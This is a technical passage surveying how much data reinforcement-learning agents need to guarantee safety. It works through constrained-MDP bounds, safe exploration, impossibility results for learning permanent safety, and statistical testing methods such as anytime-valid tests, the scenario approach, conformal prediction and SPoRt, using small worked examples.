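Testers only have to watch the states that the finished policy visits, but a learner also has to find out what happens after actions that policy will never take and in states it will never enter. Research on constrained MDPs, where the agent must keep its expected cost below a limit, shows how much data this takes.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. They compare two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the learned policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. Either way its reward must be within ε of the best possible. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer the same question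 for an agent that learns online, meaning that it has to act its way through whole runs and can't jump to a state of its choice. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the requirements are:

| How the agent learns | Small violations allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted rewards (samples) | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Online, runs of H steps (runs) | SAH³ / ε² | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

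S and A, the numbers of states and actions, appear because the learner has to sample every action in every state. The ε² appears because halving the error of an average takes four times the data. One of the three factors of H arises because Liu and colleagues let the transition probabilities differ from step to step, so there are H versions of each state to learn. The other two arise because the total reward can be as large as H, which makes an error of ε a fraction ε/H of the range. With discounted rewards, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.

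The remaining symbol, ζ, is the Slater constant, the gap between the cost limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. If the limit is 25 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 24, ζ is 1, and the learner has little room for error.

Vaswani and colleagues explain why forbidding violations takes so much more data. A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to break the limit, so the learner has to settle for a more cautious one. When ζ is small, even a slight tightening of the limit can greatly reduce the reward. To keep the loss below ε, the learner has to estimate the cost to within about εζ/H. Replacing ε with that in SAH³/ε² gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, even with a simulator. Liu and colleagues point out that this bound also applies online, because a simulator can reproduce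 anything an online learner could observe.

In the walkway example, suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit on the expected cost of a ten-step run is 0.1, so at most 10% of runs may end in a fall. The careful policy never falls, so ζ equals the limit, 0.1. With eight states (seven cells and the fall), three actions and ε = 0.1, the online formulas give 2.4 million runs if small violations are allowed and 24 billion if they aren't. The formulas omit constants, so these figures are not forecasts, but the second is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², or ten thousand. The guarantee that needs fewer runs is also much weaker, since it allows a policy that falls in 20% of runs.

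Lowering the limit to one fall in a million runs raises the strict formula's result to 2.4 × 10²⁰ runs, because costs can't be negative and so ζ can't be larger than the limit. The relaxed formula's result stays at 2.4 million, but its guarantee becomes useless, because ε = 0.1 still allows the robot to fall in about 10% of runs.

The strict figure is probably too pessimistic for rare failures, because the formula has to cover problems in which costs are common and vary widely between runs. When almost every run has zero cost, the average cost is easier to estimate, and about 100/p runs are enough to measure a policy's failure probability p to within 10%. Replacing the penalty with a limit doesn't avoid large penalties, because the algorithms in both papers turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust its weight as they learn. The strict version has to allow for weights on the order of H/ζ,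 which is about ten million for ten steps and a ζ of 10⁻⁶.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same factor of 1/(ε²ζ²) for agents judged on their long-run average reward. Vaswani and colleagues say that estimating K constraints multiplies the data needed by only log(K + 1), although the relaxed bound in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) grows in proportion to K.

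In all of this work, "zero violation" means that the final policy's expected cost is within the limit. On the walkway with a limit of 0.1, a policy with zero violation can still fall in one run in ten. Zero violation also implies little about safety during training. Liu and colleagues do bound the excess cost during training, but they sum it across runs in a way that lets cautious policies offset dangerous ones.

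None of the formulas contains a term for how rare a state is, because a state the agent seldom reaches has little effect on its expected reward. If a situation arises in one run in a million whatever the agent does, handling it as badly as possible lowers the average reward by at most a millionth of H. A learner with ε = 0.1 can ignore it and still meet its guarantee. But the situation may be one the designers care about, such as a child running into the road. Collecting a hundred examples to learn from would take about a hundred million runs.

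An agent can easily visit some rare states on purpose. In a light wind with q = 0.001, the idle robot drifts into cell 7 in only about one ten-step run in eight million, but a robot can walk there in three steps. Other rare states are outside the agent's control, such as a child appearing in front of a car. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, accept that encountering every state in training can be infeasible. They train a generative model on the states the agent has met, use it to produce others whose safety is still in doubt, and continue training the agent from those. This needs an environment that can start from any chosen state, which in practice usually means a simulator.

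### Failing in order to learn

A simulated robot can fall any number of times without real damage, but an agent that learns in the real world has to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies this as a basic obstacle.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* that an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't avoid every violation, because even its first action might be unsafe. They then ask how much violation is unavoidable. In their model, each state has an unknown cost and is unsafe if that cost is above a threshold. Each visit to an unsafe state adds the excess to a running total, and visits to safe states never reduce it.

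They prove that in the worst case the total violation must grow at least in proportion to √(ST), where T is the number of training steps. Their algorithm's total grows at roughly this rate. At that rate, a hundred times as many steps produce ten times the total violation, so the average per step falls by a factor of ten. The algorithm treats every action as safe until the data show otherwise, and it works backwards from known unsafe states to find states from which no action is sure to avoid them.

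The worst cases involve states only slightly above the threshold, which are hard to recognise but do little harm per visit. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, as a fall from the walkway does, the total stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. But the limit includes a term S²AH², which is about 19,000 for eight states, three actions and ten-step runs. The real number of falls would probably be much smaller, though it wouldn't be zero.

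In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study what makes particular problems hard. They find that safety constraints can make rewards easier to learn, because ruling out some actions also rules out some of the randomness. But the agent first has to learn which actions to rule out, which is difficult when an action barely exceeds the safety threshold or only rarely leads to a dead end (a state with no safe way to continue). If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a dead end, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tries will never reach one. They prove a lower bound showing that this difficulty makes some loss of reward unavoidable. Their algorithm needs a safe policy to exist but doesn't need to know it in advance, and in exchange they allow it to violate the constraints during training.

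Some researchers consider a limited number of failures acceptable. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among slot machines, some of them unsafe. Their rule discards every unsafe machine after a finite expected number of rounds, but the faster it works, the more likely it is to discard safe machines too. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) extends the idea to MDPs in which the agent receives a signal whenever it suffers damage. In one experiment, this agent reached its goal in all of 100 test runs, while a standard agent did so in 49 after 50,000 episodes of training. This approach may be good enough for a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture, but it doesn't help when the first failure kills someone.

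*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) sets a much stricter standard, called Safe-PAC-MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must never take a dangerous action, however long it trains, which is a much stronger requirement than limiting the risk at each step. The agent must also learn efficiently, so the number of steps on which it does more than ε worse than the best safe policy can grow only polynomially with the size and difficulty of the problem.

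They illustrate the idea with a tightrope walker who wants to cross between two skyscrapers. He can't practise on the real rope, but he can practise on a similar one a few feet off the ground. The agent does the same by trying actions in places it knows to be safe and applying the results to similar actions elsewhere. On the walkway, a robot could stand in cell 4 and watch the wind. If it knows the wind is the same everywhere, it can conclude that a gust would make it fall from cell 7, without ever having stayed there.

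For this to work, the agent needs a good deal of knowledge before it starts:

- which actions are immediately dangerous, though not which ones lead to danger later;
- an initial set of safe states and actions, within which it can move around freely;
- a measure of how similar any two actions in any two states are, with enough similarity for it to learn a safe way back from each new place before going there;
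- a number τ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ.

The proof also assumes that the agent can travel between safe states in a reasonable time. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are strong, but argue that such a strict standard requires them. The last item in the list lets the agent conclude from a finite number of tries that something can't happen. Without it, the agent could never rule out an extremely rare gust, so data alone can't provide a guarantee without a time limit.

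Assuming so little about rare events again requires a large amount of data. Seeing a transition of probability τ at least once, with 95% confidence, takes about 3/τ tries. The theorem uses a number of tries per action that grows at least as fast as S/τ², so if τ is one in a million, each action in each state needs more than 10¹² tries. Roderick and colleagues say they didn't aim for a tight bound, and their algorithm did far better in practice. In two small simulated worlds, it never reached an unsafe state, while three standard algorithms reached between 83 and 5,016 on average, even though they could use the same similarities.

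Another approach is to give the agent a policy already known to be safe. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves that an agent with such a policy can satisfy its constraint in every episode of training, and that the small number of episodes in which it needs to fall back on the safe policy grows logarithmically. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent switches to a cautious policy whenever it is too uncertain about what its actions would do. Vignola and colleagues suggest using existing data or a simulator to get the rough model and safe starting policy that their method requires.

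A learned safety check can reduce failures without such a policy, but Anderson and colleagues note that neural networks trained to predict danger can need many potentially unsafe interactions. Their method, SPICE, learns to predict only one step ahead and calculates the longer-term consequences from that. In their experiments, it had far fewer safety violations than purely neural methods, but still had some.

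An agent that starts with a safety policy can still fail where that policy is poor. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) first trains a policy solely to keep the agent safe, then relies on it while the agent learns to reach different goals. The agent was meant to make no mistakes during this second stage, but it still made some, mainly because the safety policy had too little training in parts of the state space.

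## Why no fixed amount of data can guarantee safety for ever

Every sample size so far has depended on a limit set in advance, such as a number of steps H, a discount factor, or the smallest possible transition probability τ that Roderick and colleagues assume. Without such a limit, no number of samples can guarantee safety for ever.

Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has a PAC-MDP guarantee for specifications of the form "always stay in the safe set". Such a guarantee would limit the number of bad policies during training to some N that holds whatever the transition probabilities are. An agent may still learn a safe policy in a particular environment from a finite amount of data. But that amount depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so nobody can say in advance how much data it needs, or be sure later that it has had enough.

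### Two rooms, one with a weak floor

The proof uses a very small MDP, which we can picture as two rooms. The agent starts in room A. At each step it can stay there or move to room B, which it can't leave. One room has a sound floor. In the other, the floor gives way with probability q at each step the agent spends there, which counts as a failure. (In the walkway example, q was the chance of a gust.) The agent doesn't know which floor is weak or how large q is, but during training it can restart in room A as often as it likes.

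Suppose q is one in a million. An agent that tries the weak floor for 100,000 steps has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If it then stays there instead of moving to the sound floor, which never fails, its chance of surviving ten million steps (11.6 days at ten steps a second) is about 0.005%.

To turn this into a proof, suppose that some algorithm does have the guarantee, with a confidence of 90% and an ε below one half. That fixes N before anyone chooses q. The contradiction takes four steps:

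1. No policy is good whichever floor is weak. If A is sound, a policy within ε of perfect must stay in A for ever with probability at least 1 − ε. If A is weak, the same policy fails with at least that probability.
2. Run the algorithm in a world where both floors are sound, and take its first 2N + 1 policies. Each is bad either for the world where A is weak or for the world where B is weak. So at least one of those worlds has more than N bad policies.
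3. Choose q so small that 2N + 1 steps on a weak floor pass without a collapse at least 90% of the time. In either weak-floor world, the algorithm then has at least an 80% chance of both keeping its guarantee and seeing no collapse.
4. Training without a collapse looks the same in all three worlds. So in the world with two sound floors, there must be at least an 80% chance of at most N policies that are bad if A is weak, and at least an 80% chance of at most N that are bad if B is weak. By step 2 these can't both happen, so their probabilities can't add up to 160%.

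If N is 100,000, a q of one in two million is small enough for step 3. If N is larger, we can choose a smaller q.

Testing a frozen policy doesn't solve the problem, because a clean record of any length still leaves room for a tiny failure rate per step, which would make a failure certain eventually. Daca and colleagues noted in 2017 that statistical guarantees of this kind need some prior information about the system, according to Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*.

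### Why tiny errors matter

Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if the best policy in a sufficiently accurate model is also close to the best in the real environment. Most reinforcement-learning theory relies on this property, but safety specifications lack it. However accurate the model is, its best policy can be far from the best in the real environment.

An agent on a roof can stay put, which is perfectly safe, or jump off, which is always fatal. The agent's model is wrong by one part in a billion, so in the model, staying put fails once in a billion steps and a jump leads to permanent safety once in a billion tries. Over unlimited time, staying put has no chance of success in the model, while jumping has one chance in a billion. The best policy in the model is therefore to jump, which always fails in reality. With a time limit of a million steps, the same error would be harmless,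 because it would change the chance of surviving on the roof by only about 0.1%.

Discounted rewards are robust for a similar reason, because events in the distant future hardly count. Suppose the agent in the two rooms earns 1 for each step it survives, with γ = 0.99. On the sound floor it scores 100, and on a weak floor where q is one in a million, it scores 99.99. If ε is 0.1, the agent can settle in either room and meet its guarantee, so it doesn't have to find out which floor is weak.

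With discounting, the safest policy may no longer get the highest score. Suppose the doorway to the sound room kills the agent 1% of the time, but the room is safe for ever. Going there scores 99, less than staying on the weak floor, so the agent stays, even though the floor is certain to kill it eventually. A γ above about 0.9999 would reverse that choice. But if q were one in a billion, γ would have to be above about 0.9999999, so the designers can't choose a suitable γ without knowing q.

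Alur and colleagues prove that a better choice of reward can't rule out this problem. In a four-state example where the agent has to reach a goal, every discounted reward favours the wrong policy for some transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run. They add that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

A long-run average reward matches the specification. If the agent earns 1 at every step until it fails and 0 from then on, its expected average reward equals its probability of never failing. The average reward is therefore no easier to learn than safety, and it has no PAC-MDP algorithm either.

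### Which specifications an agent can learn

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. LTL is a formal language for describing infinite runs, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies it. "Stay in the safe set for 100 steps" is finitary, but "always stay in the safe set" isn't, because a run with no failure so far can still fail at the next step. "Eventually reach the charger" isn't finitary either, because a robot that hasn't arrived may still get there.

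For every other formula, they find a cycle that a run can repeat any number of times before something decides the outcome. They then build two environments around it. In each, the agent goes round the cycle until it leaves by a transition of probability p, with one action leading to success and the other to failure. The two environments differ only in which action is which. An agent that has never seen an exit can only guess, so it needs at least

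N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. At 95% confidence that is about 2.3/p. At ten steps a second, the agent needs nearly three days if p is one in a million and over seven years if p is one in a billion. Each figure is finite, but there is no upper limit that covers every p.

The two groups worked at the same time, but their theorems differ in scope. Alur and colleagues show that at least one safety specification has no PAC-MDP algorithm. Yang and colleagues show this for every non-finitary formula, so rewording the requirement within LTL doesn't help unless the new wording has a time limit. Their result also covers agents with a simulator that can start from any state, whereas Alur and colleagues consider agents that have to reach states through their own actions. Alur and colleagues count the bad policies an algorithm produces over an endless training process, while Yang and colleagues count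 the samples it needs before it outputs a good one. Yang and colleagues say their proof works for either count.

They also tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm designed for LTL in a small environment, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell from such results how long to train.

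A later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), gives a condition that also covers objectives with numerical scores. An objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can't change the score by more than that tolerance. The proof works by cutting the run off at that point, which leaves a finite-horizon problem. Discounted rewards meet this condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, nothing after step 688 can change the total by more than 0.1. Permanent safety doesn't meet it, because a single unsafe step can change the score from 1 to 0 however late it comes.

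One objective that has been proved learnable is a version of LTL in which each "always" or "eventually" expires after a random time. If "always" has a one in ten million chance of expiring at each step, it lasts ten million steps on average. This may be close to what a robot's owner wants, and it doesn't treat a failure on the last day of service as fundamentally different from one on the day after.

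### What extra knowledge makes possible

Both theorems are about algorithms that must work in every possible environment. Knowing something about the environment can make a guarantee possible. The table shows how much each kind of knowledge helps in the two rooms, giving the number of steps needed for 95% confidence if the agent knows that exactly one floor is weak. The general bounds leave out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and p_min and T are explained below.

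| What the agent is told | Length of the guarantee | Steps needed in the two rooms | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the probabilities | None | No fixed number | None |
| The mission lasts H steps | H steps | 3H/ε | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |
| Every possible transition has probability p_min or more | For ever | 3/p_min | S³AT³/ε⁴, with T up to 2S ln(2/ε)/p_min^S |
| Which transitions are possible | For ever | 0 | Polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and a time horizon |
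| The recurrence time, T | For ever | About T | S³AT³/ε⁴ |

With a finite horizon of H steps, the agent can ignore the risk from a floor that will probably outlast the mission. It only has to rule out values of q above about ε/H. For a mission of ten million steps and ε = 1%, that takes three billion steps, or nine and a half years at ten steps a second. The general bound, which Yang and colleagues take from an existing algorithm, is far larger. With three states (two rooms and the fall) and two actions, it is about 10³¹ steps, even before adding the states the algorithm needs to keep track of the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that many researchers nevertheless use versions of LTL that describe only finite runs, because the full language is so hard to learn.

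If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, as Roderick and colleagues assume with τ, it can settle the question in the two rooms by spending 3/p_min steps on one floor. With p_min at one in a million, that takes three and a half days, and the conclusion has no time limit.

In larger environments, a dangerous outcome may take several unlikely transitions in a row, and their probabilities multiply. That is why p_min is raised to the power S in the bound on T from Perez and colleagues. The walkway in a wind with q = 0.1 has eight states and a p_min of 0.1. With ε = 5%, the bound on T is almost six billion steps, although the idle robot falls within a hundred steps in about 99% of runs.

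The transition graph shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the two rooms, an agent with the graph needs no samples to see which floor can give way. In general, the agent can work out from the graph where it could stay safe for ever. It then only has to learn how to get there, which it can do from samples.

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) uses this idea in an algorithm for LTL. Alur and colleagues and Perez and colleagues both describe the algorithm as needing the graph in advance, whereas Fu and Topcu write that the agent must have identified the graph by the time it has visited every state often enough. But an agent that visits a state a million times will probably miss a transition that has a probability of one in a billion. Its learned graph would then lack a transition that matters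 for permanent safety, so the guarantee does depend on knowing the graph or something equivalent.

Perez and colleagues require a different number, the ε-recurrence time T. Every run in a finite MDP under a fixed policy of the usual kind eventually enters a group of states that it can't leave. Under whichever policy takes longest, T is the number of steps by which the run has visited every state in such a group twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. After T steps, the agent has usually seen how the run will behave for ever. In the two rooms with ε = 5%, T is about 3/q, so anyone who can supply T already knows roughly how weak the weak floor could be.

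Their algorithm starts by treating every unfamiliar action as a route to success, which encourages the agent to try it. After enough tries, it uses the observed frequencies instead. It stops when its policy would meet only familiar actions within T steps. This explores efficiently but gives no protection during training, because the agent will try a fatal action as readily as any other.

The experiments also show how conservative the theoretical bound is. One task, on a small grid with a trap, had 12 states, four actions and a T of only 19. With ε = 5% and δ = 10%, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion altogether, to guarantee a policy within 6ε (30 percentage points) of the best. Every run that Perez and colleagues observed produced an optimal policy, and they suggest that far fewer samples would be enough in practice.

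### Is such knowledge realistic?

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) describes the parameters behind these guarantees as typically unknown. That seems right for physical systems, because nobody can name the smallest probability that a gust, a worn bearing or a pedestrian will do something unexpected. This probability also depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states. If they split one landing spot into a thousand smaller ones, each is about a thousand times less likely than the original.

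The problem can be much easier in a simulator. If the code draws one 32-bit random number per step, every possible transition has a probability of at least about one in 4.3 billion. About 13 billion steps would then settle the question of the two floors, which takes under four hours at a million steps a second. But the result applies only to the simulator, and a real floor may have weaknesses that the simulator leaves out.

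It is sometimes plausible to know the graph of a mechanical system. A train can't turn off the track in the middle of a tunnel, and the careful robot is safe on the walkway because a gust never moves it more than one cell. In both cases the knowledge comes from physics or engineering, because a transition that never appears in the data may still be possible.

Without any of this knowledge, an algorithm can still aim to reach the best policy eventually. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm does so for every LTL specification. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* provides one, using a method for reaching goals that extends to the rest of LTL. The method works in stages, refining its estimates of the unknown parameters and giving a PAC guarantee for each stage. But a guarantee of eventual success doesn't specify when the algorithm will succeed, so nobody can use it to determine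 when the agent is safe to deploy. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier, different approach by Ashok and colleagues, whose algorithm runs for a set time and reports the ε it has achieved. This ε can be 1, in which case the algorithm has guaranteed nothing.

### Is "for ever" the right demand?

The impossibility theorems don't apply to a guarantee that covers only a robot's working life, which is all an owner needs. A robot that runs continuously for ten years at ten steps a second takes about 3.2 billion steps. But the amount of data needed is still infeasible. With ε = 1%, the test in the two rooms requires 3/ε = 300 lifetimes, or 3,000 years for one robot. In practice, then, the rarity of failures is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a time limit.

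Permanent safety also has a more basic problem as a goal. If every state carries at least a tiny risk of failure, as is probably true of any real machine, every policy has zero chance of staying safe for ever. By that measure, a policy that fails at the first step is as good as any other. With a time limit or a discount factor, the measure can distinguish a robot that lasts a thousand years from one that lasts a second.

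Still, a time limit can be awkward, because software may stay in use long after its planned retirement, and a thousand copies running at once take ten years' worth of steps in under four days. A safety proof based on a model, like the one for the careful robot, often needs no time limit, because the same argument applies at every step.

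## Weaker guarantees that samples can support

Testing becomes feasible when the claim covers a limited mission and allows a moderate failure rate. By the 3/p rule, 299 missions without a failure show with 95% confidence that a frozen policy fails in at most 1% of missions. At ten steps a second, this test takes five minutes for ten-step missions, about eight hours for thousand-step missions and nearly a year for million-step missions.

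A 1% failure rate may be good enough for a warehouse robot whose failures are dropped parcels. A guarantee of that rate still holds only if the test runs are independent and match deployment conditions, and it covers only the policy tested. Several methods relax these restrictions, but each needs more data or gives a weaker guarantee.

### Checking results as they arrive

Statistical model checking uses sampled runs to estimate the probability that a system meets a formal specification. For a fixed policy, testers can run it many times and count the runs that meet the specification. The task is harder when they also want to know how well the best policy would do. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The algorithm samples transitions, calculates a range for each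 transition probability, and uses these ranges to find upper and lower limits on the best achievable probability of reaching a goal. If the limits are too far apart for the chosen tolerance ε, it collects more data and recalculates them.

The result is a PAC guarantee without a time limit, so the algorithm needs to know something about the environment in advance. Kueffner and colleagues assume it knows which transitions are possible. The algorithm also needs more data than a pass-or-fail test, because the number of samples needed to estimate a probability to within ε generally grows as 1/ε². By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate one probability to within a percentage point at 95% confidence.

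Repeating the calculation until the answer is precise enough makes a wrong answer more likely. As described earlier, extending a 299-run test after a failure raises the chance of certifying a robot that fails in 1% of runs from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing up to two extensions raises the chance to 9.4%, and allowing up to four raises it to nearly 12%. If the testers extend the test every time the robot fails it, with no limit, the robot is certain to pass eventually.

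Kueffner and colleagues trace this to the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its true value. They list six earlier MDP methods whose correctness proofs fail because each new calculation reuses the whole of δ. A seventh method avoids the mistake by giving each successive calculation a smaller share of δ, but it uses more data than necessary.

An anytime-valid test's guarantee holds however often the testers check the results and whenever they stop. In one such test, the testers keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each clean run and by 0.1 after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that result for a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs, divided by its probability for a robot that fails once in 100. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't rise on average, and its chance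 of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. Testers can therefore check after every run and certify with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% as soon as the score reaches 20.

| Failures seen | Runs in a test fixed in advance | Runs in the anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The anytime-valid test needs more runs in each row, but the testers don't have to choose a row before they start. With a fixed test, one unexpected failure ends the attempt.

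*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that any valid fixed-size test has an anytime-valid version, which lets testers check the results early and still gives the same result at the planned number of runs. Before then, this version tracks the probability that the robot will pass the full test, calculated as if the robot were only just bad enough to deserve rejection. In the 299-run test, this probability is 37% after 200 clean runs. But this version ends at run 299, so testers who want the option of continuing after a failure still need something like the score above.

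For MDPs, Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are ranges that contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. Kueffner and colleagues also changed how the algorithm chooses what to sample, so the confidence sequences don't account for all of the reduction.

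Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, is developing confidence sequences for evaluating one policy with data collected under another. The sequences hold approximately for large samples and cover a policy's long-term reward. They could show that a new policy is better on average than the current one, but they don't yet bound the probability of a rare failure.

### Fitting a certificate to sampled disturbances

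The scenario approach uses the same samples to choose a design and to limit how often it will fail. The designers leave m parameters open and collect M independent samples of the disturbance, such as measured gusts of wind. They then pick the best parameters for which the design copes with every sample. With confidence 1 − δ, the chosen design will fail to cope with at most a fraction ε of future disturbances, provided that

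M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and m = 20, the right-hand side is 200 × (6.9 + 20), or about 5,400 samples. The formula is a simplification, and an exact calculation gives about 3,700.

Each open parameter adds 2/ε samples to the requirement, or 200 in this example, because fitting a design to data makes the data weaker evidence about it. The approach requires a convex problem, which roughly means that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. In such a problem, at most m of the samples determine the solution, and the others act much like fresh tests. Choosing a neural network's weights is not a convex problem, since averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. Even if it were, a network with a million weights would need 200 million samples at ε = 1%.

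Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use the bound to fit a certificate, a function of the state that is zero or negative everywhere outside the safe set. They choose its coefficients so that, under every sampled disturbance, its value grows by at least a fixed factor at each step until the system reaches a target region. As long as the value keeps growing this way, the system can't leave the safe set. Because the function has a maximum, the system must reach the target within some number of steps, K.

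Here ε is the chance that the pattern breaks at a single step, so the guaranteed probability for K steps is only (1 − ε)ᴷ. With ε = 1%, it is 95% for five steps, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. Wu and colleagues avoid most of this loss by choosing an invariant set as the target, so that no possible disturbance can push the system out once it arrives. K then counts only the steps needed to reach the set, and the guarantee has no time limit.

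This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the method starts with much more knowledge. It assumes that the designers know the system's dynamics exactly and the full range of possible disturbances, though not how likely each one is. They find the invariant set from that knowledge, without data, and use samples only to estimate how likely the system is to reach it.

In one example, the safe set is a disc, and the largest possible invariant set covers 10% of it. With ε = 3% and 99.9% confidence, the fitted certificate covers about 87% of the disc. The guarantee weakens with distance from the target, from 97% for states one step away to 86% at five steps and 63% at fifteen. In all nine test systems, the region with at least an 80% chance of permanent safety was larger than any region certified by worst-case methods.

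They also prove that if the safe set contains no invariant set, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state. On the walkway, cells 1 to 7 are an invariant set for the careful robot, but the idle robot has none.

Wu and colleagues study dynamical systems in general, not trained policies. A frozen policy could be part of the known dynamics, but their software handles only polynomial equations, which excludes most neural networks.

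### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a safety margin. It makes no assumption about the dynamics and works with any predictor, including a neural network. Suppose a delivery robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, and its developers record the largest prediction error in each of 99 test runs. If the largest of these is 40 centimetres, the robot can keep an extra 40 centimetres away from where it expects people to be. The chance that an error in the next run exceeds this margin is at most 1%.

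If the next run is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest. With 100 runs in total, including the next one, it has a one in 100 chance of having the largest error. In general, guaranteeing a failure rate of ε takes about 1/ε runs.

That is a third of the 299 runs in the earlier test, but the guarantee is weaker. The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developers might have collected. In 37% of such sets, the chance of exceeding the margin is more than 1%, and in about 5% of them it is more than 3%. Developers who want 95% confidence that their own margin will be exceeded in at most 1% of runs still need 299 runs.

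The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the test and deployment runs is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than requiring independent runs from the same distribution. Each step in a run depends on the step before, so steps are rarely exchangeable and the developers have to score whole runs.

A learning agent also breaks exchangeability between runs. Suppose the delivery robot learns to drive faster and pedestrians start jumping out of its way. Their movements become harder to predict, and the old 40-centimetre margin may be too small. The developers can recalibrate with another 99 runs, but they have to do so after every update, and the first of those runs uses a margin that nobody has checked for the updated robot. To keep using the old data, they need a limit on how much an update can change the robot's behaviour.

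### Carrying a tested bound over to a new policy

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) provides an upper limit on a new policy's failure probability before anyone has run that policy. Its method, Safe Policy Ratio, starts from a base policy that testers have already run many times. It uses those runs to calculate an upper limit on the base policy's failure probability, ε_base, and then derives the limit for the new policy.

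The probability of a particular run is a product of several factors. The first is the probability of its starting state. Each step then contributes two more, the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the environment produces the next state. Two policies in the same environment differ only in how likely they are to choose each action. Suppose the new policy never makes any action in any state more than α times as likely as the base policy does. Then no run of T steps can become more than αᵀ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the runs that contain a failure gives

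ε_new ≤ ε_base × αᵀ

The calculation uses no model of the environment. It only requires the environment and the distribution of starting states to stay the same.

Suppose the base policy on the walkway moves left from cell 7 with probability 90% and stays put otherwise. A new policy that moves left 99% of the time has a ratio of 1.1, so over ten steps the limit grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The new policy is safer, but the limit still loosens because the method doesn't use information about which actions are dangerous. The limit has to cover the case where every increase in probability went to a harmful action at every step.

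Long missions make this much worse. The table shows how large α can be if the limit may grow at most tenfold.

| Steps in a run, T | Largest permitted ratio, α |
|---|---|
| 21 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 1.0023 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0000023 |

For a million-step mission, the new policy has to be practically identical to the old one. Bongers describes a related problem, the curse of horizon, that arises when evaluating one policy with data from another. As runs get longer, the overlap between the runs that the two policies typically produce can shrink exponentially.

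Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a circular hazard. They trained the base policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, which involved some violations, and then ran it about 10,000 times. They calculated an ε_base of 0.9% with a δ of one in ten million. The robot must have failed in several dozen of those runs, since 10,000 runs without a failure would have given about 0.16%. To keep T small, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum run length from 100 steps to 21.

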